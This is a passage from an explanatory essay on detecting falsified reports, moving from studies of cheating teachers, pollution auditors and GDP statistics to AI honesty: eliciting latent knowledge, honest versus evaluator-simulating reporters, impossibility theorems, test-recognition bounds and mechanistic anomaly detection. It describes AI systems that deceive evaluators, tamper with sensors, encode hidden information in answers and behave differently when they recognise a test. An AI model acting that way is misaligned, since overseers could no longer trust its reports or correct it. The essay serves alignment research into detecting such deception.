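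Across all pollutants, 56% of back-checks under the usual system were within the limits, while the share auditors reported as within the limits was 29 percentage points higher. The reform reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at reformed plants than at the others, so better auditors joining the reformed system can't explain the improvement.

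The 29-point gap is a difference between two averages, and the study did not establish which individual readings were false. Pollution varies from day to day, so an accurate audit reading can differ from a back-check ten days later. Plants also knew when the auditor would come but not when the engineers would. Some may have run their filters properly for the audit, so part of the gap may come from accurate readings on unusually clean days. But this would not easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues also expected the reform to make such clean-ups more common, if anything, which would have made the auditors' improvement look smaller than it was.

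The experiment cannot show which part of the reform worked, because every reformed plant received the whole package. The timing suggests that payment for accuracy mattered, since reported pollution at reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the other plants when it began in the second year. But the researchers did not randomise the start of these payments, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

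More honest audits also led plants to pollute less. Six months after the last audit, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed audit system, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over the limit, so accurate reports posed the greatest risk to plants far above it. Duflo and colleagues caution that these benefits might shrink over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

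### China's air before and after automation

Chinese cities used to measure their own air pollution and report it to the central government, which judged local officials partly on the results. Officials could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. Earlier researchers noticed irregularities around a score of 100 on the official pollution index but could not tell whether officials also falsified readings further from that threshold.

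From 2012, the government connected monitoring stations to a system that sent their readings to Beijing in real time. For *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues collected the exact date on which each of 654 stations in 123 cities was connected. They used a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares data just before and just after a cut-off. It assumes that nothing else affecting the readings changes abruptly at that point.

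Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. The working paper of the same title, first issued by Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), gives the increase as 35 micrograms per cubic metre. The average after automation was 99.5, so the 35% is relative to the new level rather than the old one.

Satellite measurements of how much sunlight particles in the air block did not jump when the stations were automated, and neither did readings from American consulates in five Chinese cities. This is evidence against the main rival explanation, that the air became dirtier. The satellite data were monthly and the station data daily, but the stations' PM10 readings also jumped when Greenstone and colleagues used monthly averages.

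Greenstone and colleagues also considered changes in how stations collected the data. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, but the government raised the minimum number of hours of data required for a daily average from 12 to 20. They found that this rule alone could not have produced the jump. The weather also did not change abruptly.

Officials may also have timed automation to hide earlier falsification, for example by switching just before a seasonal improvement in air quality. This is less likely in the 84 cities that waited until the government's deadline, and the jump there was even larger, at 57 micrograms.

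The pattern across pollutants also suggests deliberate falsification. PM10 determined a city's official score more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain from underreporting other pollutants. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% after automation, and sulphur dioxide showed no statistically significant change.

Greenstone and colleagues then estimated the jump separately in 74 cities with enough data. It was positive in more than 70% of them and statistically significant in 33, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the published article. If no city had falsified its data, about two of the 74 would have shown a significant rise by chance, so most of the 33 had probably falsified theirs. Cities without a significant jump may also have falsified some readings, because pollution varies so much that a small change is hard to detect. Even a clear jump does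 not show which official was responsible or which days' figures were false.

To correct the old data, the researchers trained a neural network on readings from after automation to predict PM10 from satellite measurements and the weather. They then applied it to earlier dates, and its predictions were on average 29% higher than the figures the cities had reported. This estimates past falsification more directly, but it assumes that the relationship between the satellite data and PM10 stayed the same. The network explained 81% of the variation in the later data, so a gap at one station in one month could still be a prediction error.

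### Economic growth and night lights

National governments calculate their own economic growth, and others cannot easily repeat the calculation. Satellites provide a second measure, because places usually become brighter at night as they become richer. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) developed a method for combining night lights with official figures. For countries with poor statistics, they recommend giving the two roughly equal weight.

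*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) used the same kind of data to look for exaggeration. It compares how much reported gross domestic product (GDP) grows for a given increase in night lights in autocracies and in democracies. Suppose a 10% increase in light typically goes with 3% growth in a democracy's official figures but about 4% in an autocracy's. If the true relationship is the same in both, the autocracy is overstating its growth by about a third. From the real data, Martinez estimates an overstatement of about 35%.

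Martinez needs the comparison with democracies because, as with the solar plant's meter, an autocracy's own data cannot show whether its government inflates every growth figure by the same proportion or its lights respond less to growth. Using democracies to estimate how lights respond to growth assumes that democracies report their growth honestly and that lights would respond in the same way in autocracies.

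Autocracies might differ from democracies in other ways that affect this relationship. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found that the gap remained after accounting for the structure of the economy, the quality of statistical agencies, urbanisation and access to electricity. This makes those explanations less likely, but some unmeasured difference could still be responsible for the gap.

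Innocent differences in how countries use electric light are a less likely explanation for the gap, because they would also have to explain its timing and which parts of GDP are inflated. The gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid, all times when a government has more reason to exaggerate. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez says the exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot easily check. He says it is absent from areas such as international trade, where a country's partners keep their own records.

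The assumption that democracies report honestly is more questionable. In a CESifo working paper, Chan and colleagues used night lights to study misreporting in democracies and found that overstating growth by around 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in the share of voters who intended to support the government. If democracies exaggerate too, Martinez's 35% measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate, and their total overstatement is larger.

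The estimate is also an average over many countries and years. Night lights are too rough a measure of growth to show that a particular government falsified its growth figure for a particular year, because an unusual gap could come from a new lighting programme or a change in industry.

### What the falsifiers could not control

| Study | Added source of information | Level at which it identified falsification |
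|---|---|---|
| Jacob and Levitt | Answer patterns, next year's scores and retests | A citywide rate, then individual classes through the retests |
| Duflo and colleagues | Unannounced back-checks | A rate for each group of plants |
| Greenstone and colleagues | Automated readings, with satellites as a check | An average change, overall and for each city |
| Martinez | Night lights | An average for autocracies compared with democracies |

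Most of these sources were outside the falsifier's control, as supervised retests were for Chicago teachers and satellite data were for city officials. The answer patterns are an exception, because the cheating teachers produced them. They were useful only because few teachers would have expected anyone to analyse them. Jacob and Levitt's simulations show how much harder it is to detect moderate cheating when the changes are scattered.

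This kind of check may not stay a surprise. Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that auditors under the usual system became more accurate after one of their plants had a back-check, apparently because they realised that someone might compare their readings with the truth. An AI could learn the same thing from a single failed deception, or from reading about the method in advance.

These methods would have missed some falsification even if nobody had adapted to them. In Gujarat, auditors and engineers took samples at the same outlet, so neither would have measured waste that a plant released somewhere else. Some Chinese officials reportedly sprayed water in front of monitors, which lowers the readings of both automated and manual stations. If they sprayed equally before and after automation, the spraying would not have contributed to the jump in readings.

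A Chicago teacher could cheat by giving pupils extra time, which would not produce unusual answer patterns. Jacob and Levitt therefore call their estimate of 4–5% of classrooms a minimum, and they cannot tell from their data how much higher the true rate is.

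## What behaviour alone reveals about an AI's honesty

The teachers in Chicago and the auditors in Gujarat presumably knew which of their figures were false, but asking them would not have helped. An AI might be easier to question, because its developers control how it learns to answer. If an AI reported what it had worked out about the vault, the owner would know which "safe" readings to ignore, even if the AI could tamper with every sensor.

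Christiano and colleagues use the term *eliciting latent knowledge* for the problem of training a capable AI to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot see. Overseers can reward only the answers they judge to be right, so an AI could learn to give the answers they would accept, whether or not these match what it has worked out.

### Two reporters with the same training record

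The obvious approach starts from the vault's predictor, which already has to work out what is happening in the room to predict the footage. Developers add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the same computations to answer questions in plain language. They train it on nights that people fully understand, for example because a much weaker AI is running the vault, and hope it will also answer correctly on nights that nobody understands.

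Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. An *honest reporter* translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, for instance, the honest reporter finds the points where the diamond is and checks whether they are inside the vault. An *evaluation simulator* works out what the evaluator would conclude from the footage and the AI's actions, and gives that answer. (Christiano and colleagues call them the direct translator and the human simulator.)

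| What happens | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | "safe" | "safe" | Yes |
| The camera shows a thief taking it | "lost" | "lost" | Yes |
| Someone tapes over the lens and takes it | "lost" | "lost" | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind false footage that no person can recognise | "lost" | "safe" | No |

The two reporters give the same answers wherever the evaluator is right, so they earn the same reward. More training data of this kind cannot favour either. The last row would tell them apart, but the developers can't include it because they don't know the right answer.

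If the evaluator has only the sensor to go on, the simulator's answers simply repeat the readings.

| Per thousand nights | Vault A | Vault B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor shows "safe" | 900 | 900 |
| Honest reporter answers "safe" | 900 | 600 |
| Evaluation simulator answers "safe" | 900 | 900 |

An owner who hears "safe" on 900 nights could have either type of reporter in Vault A or a simulator in Vault B, so the answers have not made the vaults distinguishable. But if the reporter answers "lost" on 300 nights when the sensor shows "safe", the owner has a good reason to open the door.

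### Rewarding simple, fast or consistent answers

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would always produce the honest reporter. They rejected a method if they could describe a single plausible AI for which it would fail, even if that AI was unlikely.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers better training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then answer the training questions. That person would know the right answers even where an onlooker would be wrong, so a reporter that simulates the onlooker would lose reward. But the reporter could simulate an ideal investigator who checks for every trick a human might think of. This investigator would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach the evaluators more physics, but a gap would remain if the vault's AI still knew things that the assisted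 evaluators did not.

Another approach is to penalise features of the reporter's computation as well as wrong answers. Penalising complexity may favour the honest reporter, but only until the AI's picture of the world becomes so detailed that the simulator is simpler. The honest reporter needs only a dictionary between the AI's concepts and ours, while the simulator needs a model of how people reason. The size of that model depends only on people, but the dictionary grows with the AI's picture of the world. For an AI that thinks in terms of atoms, even "how many people are in the room?" may need a long translation.

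Speed has a similar weakness. The honest reporter can look up what the predictor has already inferred, while the simulator has to work out what a human would conclude from the footage. But the lookup may be slow in a very large predictor, and the human's conclusions may be easy to reproduce. Christiano and colleagues were less sure of this counterexample, because well-chosen training questions might make those conclusions hard enough to reproduce.

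"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers rewarding reporters that answer from an early stage of the predictor's calculation, before the predictor has worked out what the camera will show. The counterexample is a thief who hacks the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the hack has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will actually be safe is still undecided. The simulator, which reports what people will believe, can therefore answer sooner than an honest reporter.

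A consistency check would compare answers across many nights. If two nights were nearly identical, but the tampering was obvious on one and well hidden on the other, a simulator would report only the obvious case, and people might notice the discrepancy. But a reporter could learn to pass the check by making up answers that fit together. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this could take less computation than honest translation, but called their argument "very far from watertight".

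In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes for proposals that survived every counterexample it had already published. It then found new counterexamples to these proposals, sometimes by making further pessimistic assumptions.

One of the winning ideas was to penalise sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond, and does it faster with each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera misses it. The simulator's answer jumps from "lost" to "safe", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. But to apply the penalty, the developers would have to use the predictor's internal state to judge which situations are similar. If the predictor stores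 its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but describes a very different world, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task, since true answers should be more useful than a simulated human's beliefs. A dishonest reporter could still earn the reward by using its answers as a code. For questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, it could give whatever answers pass the most information to the second AI.

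These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but they give little evidence of how often it would. They also do not rule out a method that nobody has thought of yet.

### From counterexamples to a theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that covers a whole class of training methods, where earlier work had searched for counterexamples. The paper describes the AI's situation with a *causal influence diagram*, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for the AI's decisions and diamonds for its reward. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a decision means the AI has that information when it decides.

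One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers give it measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, which they also see. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to them. But nobody measures sunshine directly, so there can be no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The developers can reward an answer about sunshine only for agreeing with something they observe.

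The proof depends on a distinction between truth and honesty. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the AI considers most likely, given its model of the world and what it has observed. Friedl and colleagues compare the AI to a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee repeats one of their mistakes, the call is honest but not truthful. A referee who overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes is also honest.

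Honesty in this sense is a fairly weak requirement. An AI that thinks the diamond is 51% likely to be safe is honest if it just says "safe", although an owner would want to know about the 49% chance that it isn't.

Rewarding truth can encourage honesty. If an infallible video review checks every call, a referee who wants to be right as often as possible should always make the call that seems most likely to be correct. Friedl and colleagues also prove that the honest answers of a sufficiently capable AI are exactly the truthful ones, provided that its observations are enough to determine the truth and its answers don't change the facts it is asked about. Developers who could always check the truth would therefore have a way to reward honesty directly.

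An AI's behaviour may not reveal whether it is honest when people cannot always check its answers. Suppose an AI learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels, and the engineer labels a thousand training examples without a mistake. An AI that reports whether the code is correct scores 1,000 out of 1,000, and so does one that predicts the engineer's label. Then both AIs label a hundred programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest AI calls every program incorrect if it can detect the faults, while the AI that predicts the engineer's label calls them all correct.

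The general result behind this example, Lemma 1, concerns any two goals that the training environment cannot tell apart. Let U be the goal that the developers reward and Ũ some other goal. The lemma has three premises:

- In every training situation, U and Ũ have the same set of best policies.
- In some situation outside training, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by the standard of U.
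- The training method may produce any AI that acts optimally for U in the training situations.

The method may therefore produce an AI that pursues Ũ. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues consider an AI that acts optimally for Ũ everywhere. By the first premise, it also acts optimally for U throughout training, so by the third premise the method may produce it. By the second premise, it will do very badly by the developers' standard in some situation outside training.

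Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty, where the two goals are truthful answers and agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some other situation, a method that does not favour any one of several equally capable AIs may produce the evaluation simulator.

Theorem 5.1 has a stronger conclusion for evaluators who make "learnable" mistakes in training, meaning mistakes an AI can predict. In that case, every AI that earns the maximum reward is dishonest. Suppose an evaluator judges a thousand answers about the vault and gets 20 wrong, always by mistaking a certain glass copy for the diamond. An AI that learns this pattern can agree with the evaluator all thousand times, whereas an honest one agrees only 980 times. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because no AI can predict them. If the 20 mistakes were random, an honest AI and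 one that simulates the evaluator would both agree with the evaluator about 980 times.

### How much the theorem rules out

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the training method is "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem therefore shows that these developers cannot be certain of getting an honest AI, but it does not give the probability of getting a dishonest one. A method that produced an honest AI 999 times in 1,000 would still count as indifferent if the developers could not rule out getting a dishonest one.

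The title therefore sounds stronger than the result. If we assume that the method may produce any AI that does perfectly in training, we only need to show that one of those AIs is dishonest, and Christiano and colleagues had already described one. The proof adds a precise list of conditions, so anyone proposing a solution can say which ones it breaks. A method that uses information from inside the AI might break the indifference condition by treating an honest reporter and a simulator differently. Developers could also break this condition without looking inside the AI, if they had good evidence that training usually favours honest answers.

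Theorem 5.1 does not need this indifference, but it assumes that training finds an AI with the maximum possible reward. In the glass copies example, the honest reporter loses only 2% of the reward. Real training might stop before it removes that loss, particularly if the evaluator's mistakes are rare and follow a complicated pattern.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so that a question about "the diamond" has a clear meaning for both. Christiano and colleagues thought a mismatch between human and AI concepts might be a central part of the problem. Without shared variables, it could be hard even to define an honest answer.

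### When the AI can recognise the test

Developers might test the AI to find out which reporter they have, using questions to which they secretly know the answers. But the AI may recognise the test and behave differently, which is the same difficulty the owner of Vault B had with removals.

Santos-Grueiro treats this as an identification problem in which the data depend on how the evaluator collects them. In the paper's notation, an AI chooses action a with probability π(a | h, z), where h is the conversation so far and z is any information correlated with being under test. The problem arises if the AI's behaviour responds to z, which could be the style of the questions, even if the AI forms no belief about being tested.

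The main theorem assumes that the evaluator observes a finite set of situations, that the AIs under consideration can respond to z, and that two of them behave identically in the test but differently elsewhere. Those two are then observationally equivalent in any test of this kind. This result follows mostly from the last assumption, which could hold even if no AI could recognise a test. In that case, the evaluator could reduce the problem by testing more of the situations that occur in real use. If an AI can recognise tests, it may behave differently in a test than in an otherwise identical situation in real use, and adding more tests that it can recognise would not help.

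Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an imaginary robot that has to get past pools of lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in every test, but in real use they are there only half the time. A robot would pass the tests if it always avoids lava, if it steers by the guardrails and gets lost without them, or if it takes a risky shortcut whenever they are missing. The test results therefore can't show whether a robot is reliable, fragile or following a different objective. Santos-Grueiro also shows with a small language model that this kind of test-dependent behaviour can occur in practice.

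How far behaviour can differ depends on how much the AI's observations reveal about whether it is under test. If tests and real use are equally common, the bound is

V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the most that the probability of any kind of action can differ between tests and real use. I is the mutual information between what the AI observes and whether it is being tested. It ranges from 0, when the observations give no clue that the AI is or isn't being tested, to about 0.69, when they reveal it with certainty.

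Suppose an AI's only clue to whether it is being tested is a phrase that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of real cases. I is then about 0.005, so V can be at most 0.1. An AI that misbehaves whenever the phrase is missing reaches this limit, but it misbehaves in 45% of tests as well as 55% of real cases, so the tests would quickly expose it. To pass every test, it would need a clue that appears only in real use, and for the same value of I, such a clue could appear in only about 1.4% of real cases. Making tests hard to recognise therefore limits how often an AI that passes them all could misbehave in real use, although 1.4% may still be too much if a single failure is a disaster.

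The bound covers everything the AI observes, including its opportunities. If real use offers a chance to steal something valuable and no test does, the AI can treat that chance as evidence that it is not being tested.

### Many goals behind the same behaviour

Researchers had met a related problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. There are always many, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour optimal.

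More varied data can remove some of this ambiguity. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify an agent's reward, but *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, offers a resolution for agents with a particular incentive to vary their actions. Observing the agent in several environments also helps, much as a change of regime helped economists tell two theories of money apart.

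These results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that we know how it falls short. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

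Even if we knew exactly what the AI in Vault B does, its behaviour would fit three descriptions. The AI might be good at pursuing "safe" readings, it might want accurate readings and choose the worst possible means of getting them, or it might have no goal and just follow a fixed rule. Only the first description seems reasonable, so we might expect Occam's razor to select it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal its goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Suppose a planner does the best it can for a reward R. If we reverse both, so that the planner does the worst it can for the opposite of R, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes between a goal and its exact opposite.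 A description in which the agent just follows a fixed rule may even have a shorter program than the reasonable description, because it doesn't need a separate account of the agent's goals and biases.

This argument depends on which programming language we use to measure length, and parts of it are informal. But it suggests that the problem with penalising complex reporters is not limited to the vault example. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible goal or planner, and cannot get these from observation alone. Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily reduce this ambiguity, unlike the one Ng and Russell studied.

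The result was about human preferences, and it matters less for an overseer who only needs to predict an AI. Someone who knows what an AI would do in every situation can predict it without knowing its goals. The vault's overseers know less than that, because they have seen the AI's answers only in training.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for when ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) the decision we would make if we knew R. The ambiguity is harmless if

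f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. Doubling all rewards, for example, doesn't change which policy is best, so an engineer who only wants the best policy need not know the scale.

The same test works for reporters if f is the record of a reporter's answers in training and g is the owner's decision about a plan. The owner doesn't need to know which reporter they have for plans that the evaluator would judge correctly, because both reporters give the same answer. The difference matters when a plan includes well-hidden tampering, because the owner would refuse the plan with the honest reporter but approve it with the simulator, even though both reporters have the same training record.

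### Predicting an AI in new settings

Even when an AI's behaviour does not identify its model of the world, that behaviour may narrow down what the AI will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates by how much. It assumes that the AI acts on a causal model, chooses the action that is best according to that model, and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where we have observed it.

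Bellot and colleagues give an example in which an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. The AI might have learned either of two models. Both make the same predictions for ordinary patients, including how often each blood pressure occurs with each outcome, but they make different predictions for patients who take the other drug.

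| Share of patients with a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the extra drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the extra drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose treatment 1 for the new patients if it had learned the first model and treatment 0 if it had learned the second. Its past behaviour still narrows the possibilities. Across all the models that fit, the advantage it sees in treatment 1 lies between −40 and +80 percentage points, compared with −100 to +100 without any data.

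The range narrows if the new setting resembles the old one. Suppose that 90% of ordinary patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and that 80% of them did well on treatment 1 but only 30% on treatment 0. In the worst case for treatment 1, the other 10% would all do badly on it and well on treatment 0. Treatment 1 would then succeed for 72% of all patients and treatment 0 for 37%. The AI must therefore prefer treatment 1, whichever model it has learned.

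Bellot and colleagues prove that no decision can be ruled out if we know only that something about the patients will change, but not how. The same is true if the AI's real goal can differ from the measured one in any way. They can still find limits by assuming that the two goals are closely related. In the example, suppose that at least 90% of the outcomes measured as good are also good by the AI's own goal. The lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 then falls from −40 to −64 points, which is looser but still informative.

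For the vault, the corresponding assumption would be that the AI's real goal stays close to truthful answers even when the evaluator is wrong. An evaluation simulator violates this assumption in exactly the cases that worry the owner, and no one can detect the violation from its training record. Such bounds are therefore most useful to someone who already has other reasons to trust the AI's goal.

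### Whether training favours honest answers

Those grounds might come from the training process. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, but standard curve-fitting methods tend to select smooth ones, which often predict new points well. Similarly, many reporters fit the training answers, but training may be more likely to produce some than others. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that honest translation is the most natural way for an AI to answer, since the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene. In 2021 Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that the problem can be solved even in the worst case.

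The Alignment Research Center describes a related view as common among machine-learning researchers. On this view, honest translation may be the easiest way for the reporter to answer early in training, when the predictor is simple. The reporter would then stay honest as the predictor improves, because each small improvement requires only a small addition to the dictionary, while switching to simulation would require a whole model of the evaluator at once.

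The Center's counterexample is a predictor that starts representing the world in a second, very different way. The honest reporter would then need a second dictionary to translate it, and building that might be harder than adding a simulator for the new part. The resulting reporter could be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor stores them.

Experiments could help settle this. Friedl and colleagues would like to see studies of "easy-to-hard generalisation", among other work. Developers could train a reporter on questions that an evaluator answers correctly, then test it on questions that the same evaluator would get wrong but whose answers the developers know from another source. An honest reporter and a simulator would give different answers. If 20 independent training runs all produced honest reporters, the developers could be 95% confident that the method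 produces simulators less than 14% of the time in that setting.

Repeating the experiment with increasingly capable AIs would be more informative, because most of the counterexamples involve a predictor that has outgrown human concepts. If the share of honest reporters stayed high as the AIs improved, that would support the optimistic view. Developers could also add predictable mistakes to the evaluator's judgements. A reporter that stayed honest despite losing 2% of its reward would be evidence that training favours honesty by a real margin, not just when both kinds of reporter earn the same reward.

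The AI may recognise such experiments, and they can use only deceptions that somebody can detect, because the developers have to know the right answers. A reporter that passes might be honest, or it might be simulating a better-informed evaluator, such as the developers themselves. An honest reporter and a simulating one would still give different answers about tampering that even the developers could not detect.

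## Whether looking inside the AI can separate the two mechanisms

An honest reporter and an evaluation simulator can give identical answers throughout training, but they calculate those answers differently. If developers record the calculations as well as the answers, the two may no longer be observationally equivalent.

A difference in the calculations is not by itself evidence of dishonesty. One program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result, and both would be right. So developers need a way to decide which internal differences matter.

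### Checking whether a reading looks good for the usual reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means checking whether a model's output on a new input arises for the same internal reason as on trusted inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (the abbreviation stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes how this might work for the vault's predictor:

1. The developers collect nights on which they are sure that nobody tampered with anything, and on which the predictor expects the cameras to show the diamond.
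2. They look for an explanation of this expectation in the predictor's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms.
3. For each new plan with good predicted footage, they check whether the same explanation still accounts for the footage. If it doesn't, they treat the plan as suspect.

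Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same because the robber chose a fake that reflects light in the same way. The usual explanation, that the arrangement of atoms is stable, no longer holds. It would fail even if the fake were an atom-for-atom copy, because a diamond normally keeps its shape when small disturbances don't move its atoms, whereas here a large disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind.

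The developers need only trusted examples without tampering, so they don't have to recognise tampering or even imagine what form it might take. But those examples must really be free of it, since any tampering among them would become part of the usual reason.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, so it may flag a snowstorm that the predictor handles normally and miss an ordinary-looking plan that the predictor handles abnormally. In the Center's notation, f(x) measures some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a safe diamond. For a new input x*, the Center's detector estimates how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f comes from the same causes that make f vary on trusted data.

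A smaller test case uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A "glider" is a pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors are 50 cells apart on a diagonal, and in training the second always fires 200 steps after the first because one glider passes both. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same delay. The readings are identical, so a detector would have to find the difference in the model's calculation.

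The proposal lacks a precise definition of "explanation". The Center doesn't expect to prove that a large network's weights lead to a given prediction, so it has looked for a weaker standard. One candidate is a *heuristic argument*, which estimates what a calculation will do by assuming quantities are unrelated until someone points out why they are related.

### Harmless novelty and half-finished tampering

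A good outcome can also have a new cause. David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots. The AI's own swarm shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. The cameras are accurate and the diamond is safe, but nothing like this happened on the trusted nights, so a detector might well raise an alarm. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill could set off a false alarm. Others at the Center expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases. The disagreement can't be settled without a working algorithm.

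As a remedy, the Center proposes looking for a feature that tampering has and harmless novelty lacks. Tampering tends to produce an incoherent picture when only half done. Suppose a thief will come tonight and can get in through either the door or the window. One plan keeps the thief out by locking both, and another lets the thief in and falsifies the vault's two cameras.

| Step left out | Plan that locks the door and the window | Plan that falsifies cameras 1 and 2 |
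|---|---|---|
| None | Both cameras show the diamond | Both cameras show the diamond |
| First | Both show an empty pedestal | Only camera 2 shows the diamond |
| Second | Both show an empty pedestal | Only camera 1 shows the diamond |
| Both | Both show an empty pedestal | Both show an empty pedestal |

The developers would use the predictor to work out what the cameras would show after each incomplete version of a plan, and reject the plan if the cameras ever disagreed. Leaving out a step breaks the coordination between masked sensors, so this test could expose an AI that masks all its sensors together, which comparing the actual readings cannot do. The incomplete plans are run only inside the predictor, so testing them doesn't put the diamond at risk.

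Matolcsi objects that a plan might tamper with the cameras indirectly, by hiring people or building another AI to do it, and that half of such a plan would probably produce either competent tampering or none. The developers could try to delete part of the explanation instead, such as the fact that the hired people will falsify camera 1. But an explanation of honest success also contains facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the predicted picture would stay coherent if that fact were deleted.

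The test could also reject an honest plan. If the robber tries to falsify both cameras and the AI defends both, leaving out one of the AI's defensive steps would make the cameras disagree. The Center acknowledges this problem and has no solution. A plan with 20 steps has more than a million incomplete versions to check, but this worries Matolcsi less because a clever search might not need to try them all.

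The test would also have difficulty with a good fake diamond, because one fake fools every camera at once. Leaving out the step that puts the fake on the pedestal gives a coherent picture of an empty pedestal. The test therefore works best when each sensor has to be tampered with separately.

### A composite number that passes for a prime

Even if tampering always involves a distinct mechanism, there may be no fast way to tell which mechanism produced a given prediction. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano explores this possibility with an analogy from number theory.

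The Fermat test is a quick check for whether a number n is prime. We pick a smaller number a, called the base, divide aⁿ by n and see whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes for every base, but most other numbers fail within a few tries. With n = 15 and a = 2, for instance, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2.

The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, but it passes the test for every base a. If a prime p doesn't divide a, then a^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the three primes that doesn't divide a, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes does divide a, both remainders are 0. So a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder for all three primes, and therefore also when divided by 561.

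A prime n passes for a simpler reason: its only prime factor p is n itself, so p − 1 equals n − 1. Composite numbers that pass for every base are called Carmichael numbers. In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a good reading, a prime to a safe diamond, and a Carmichael number to successful tampering.

Carmichael numbers are rare. There are 7 below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, so a randomly chosen number that passes the Fermat test for every base is almost certainly prime. But searching for a number with some further property can change this. For example, numbers whose digits add up to 12 are all divisible by 3, so none is prime, and a search for one that counts upwards and applies the test with every base will stop at the Carmichael number 561. Similarly, tampering might be rare among ordinary plans but common among those that an AI finds by searching for good readings.

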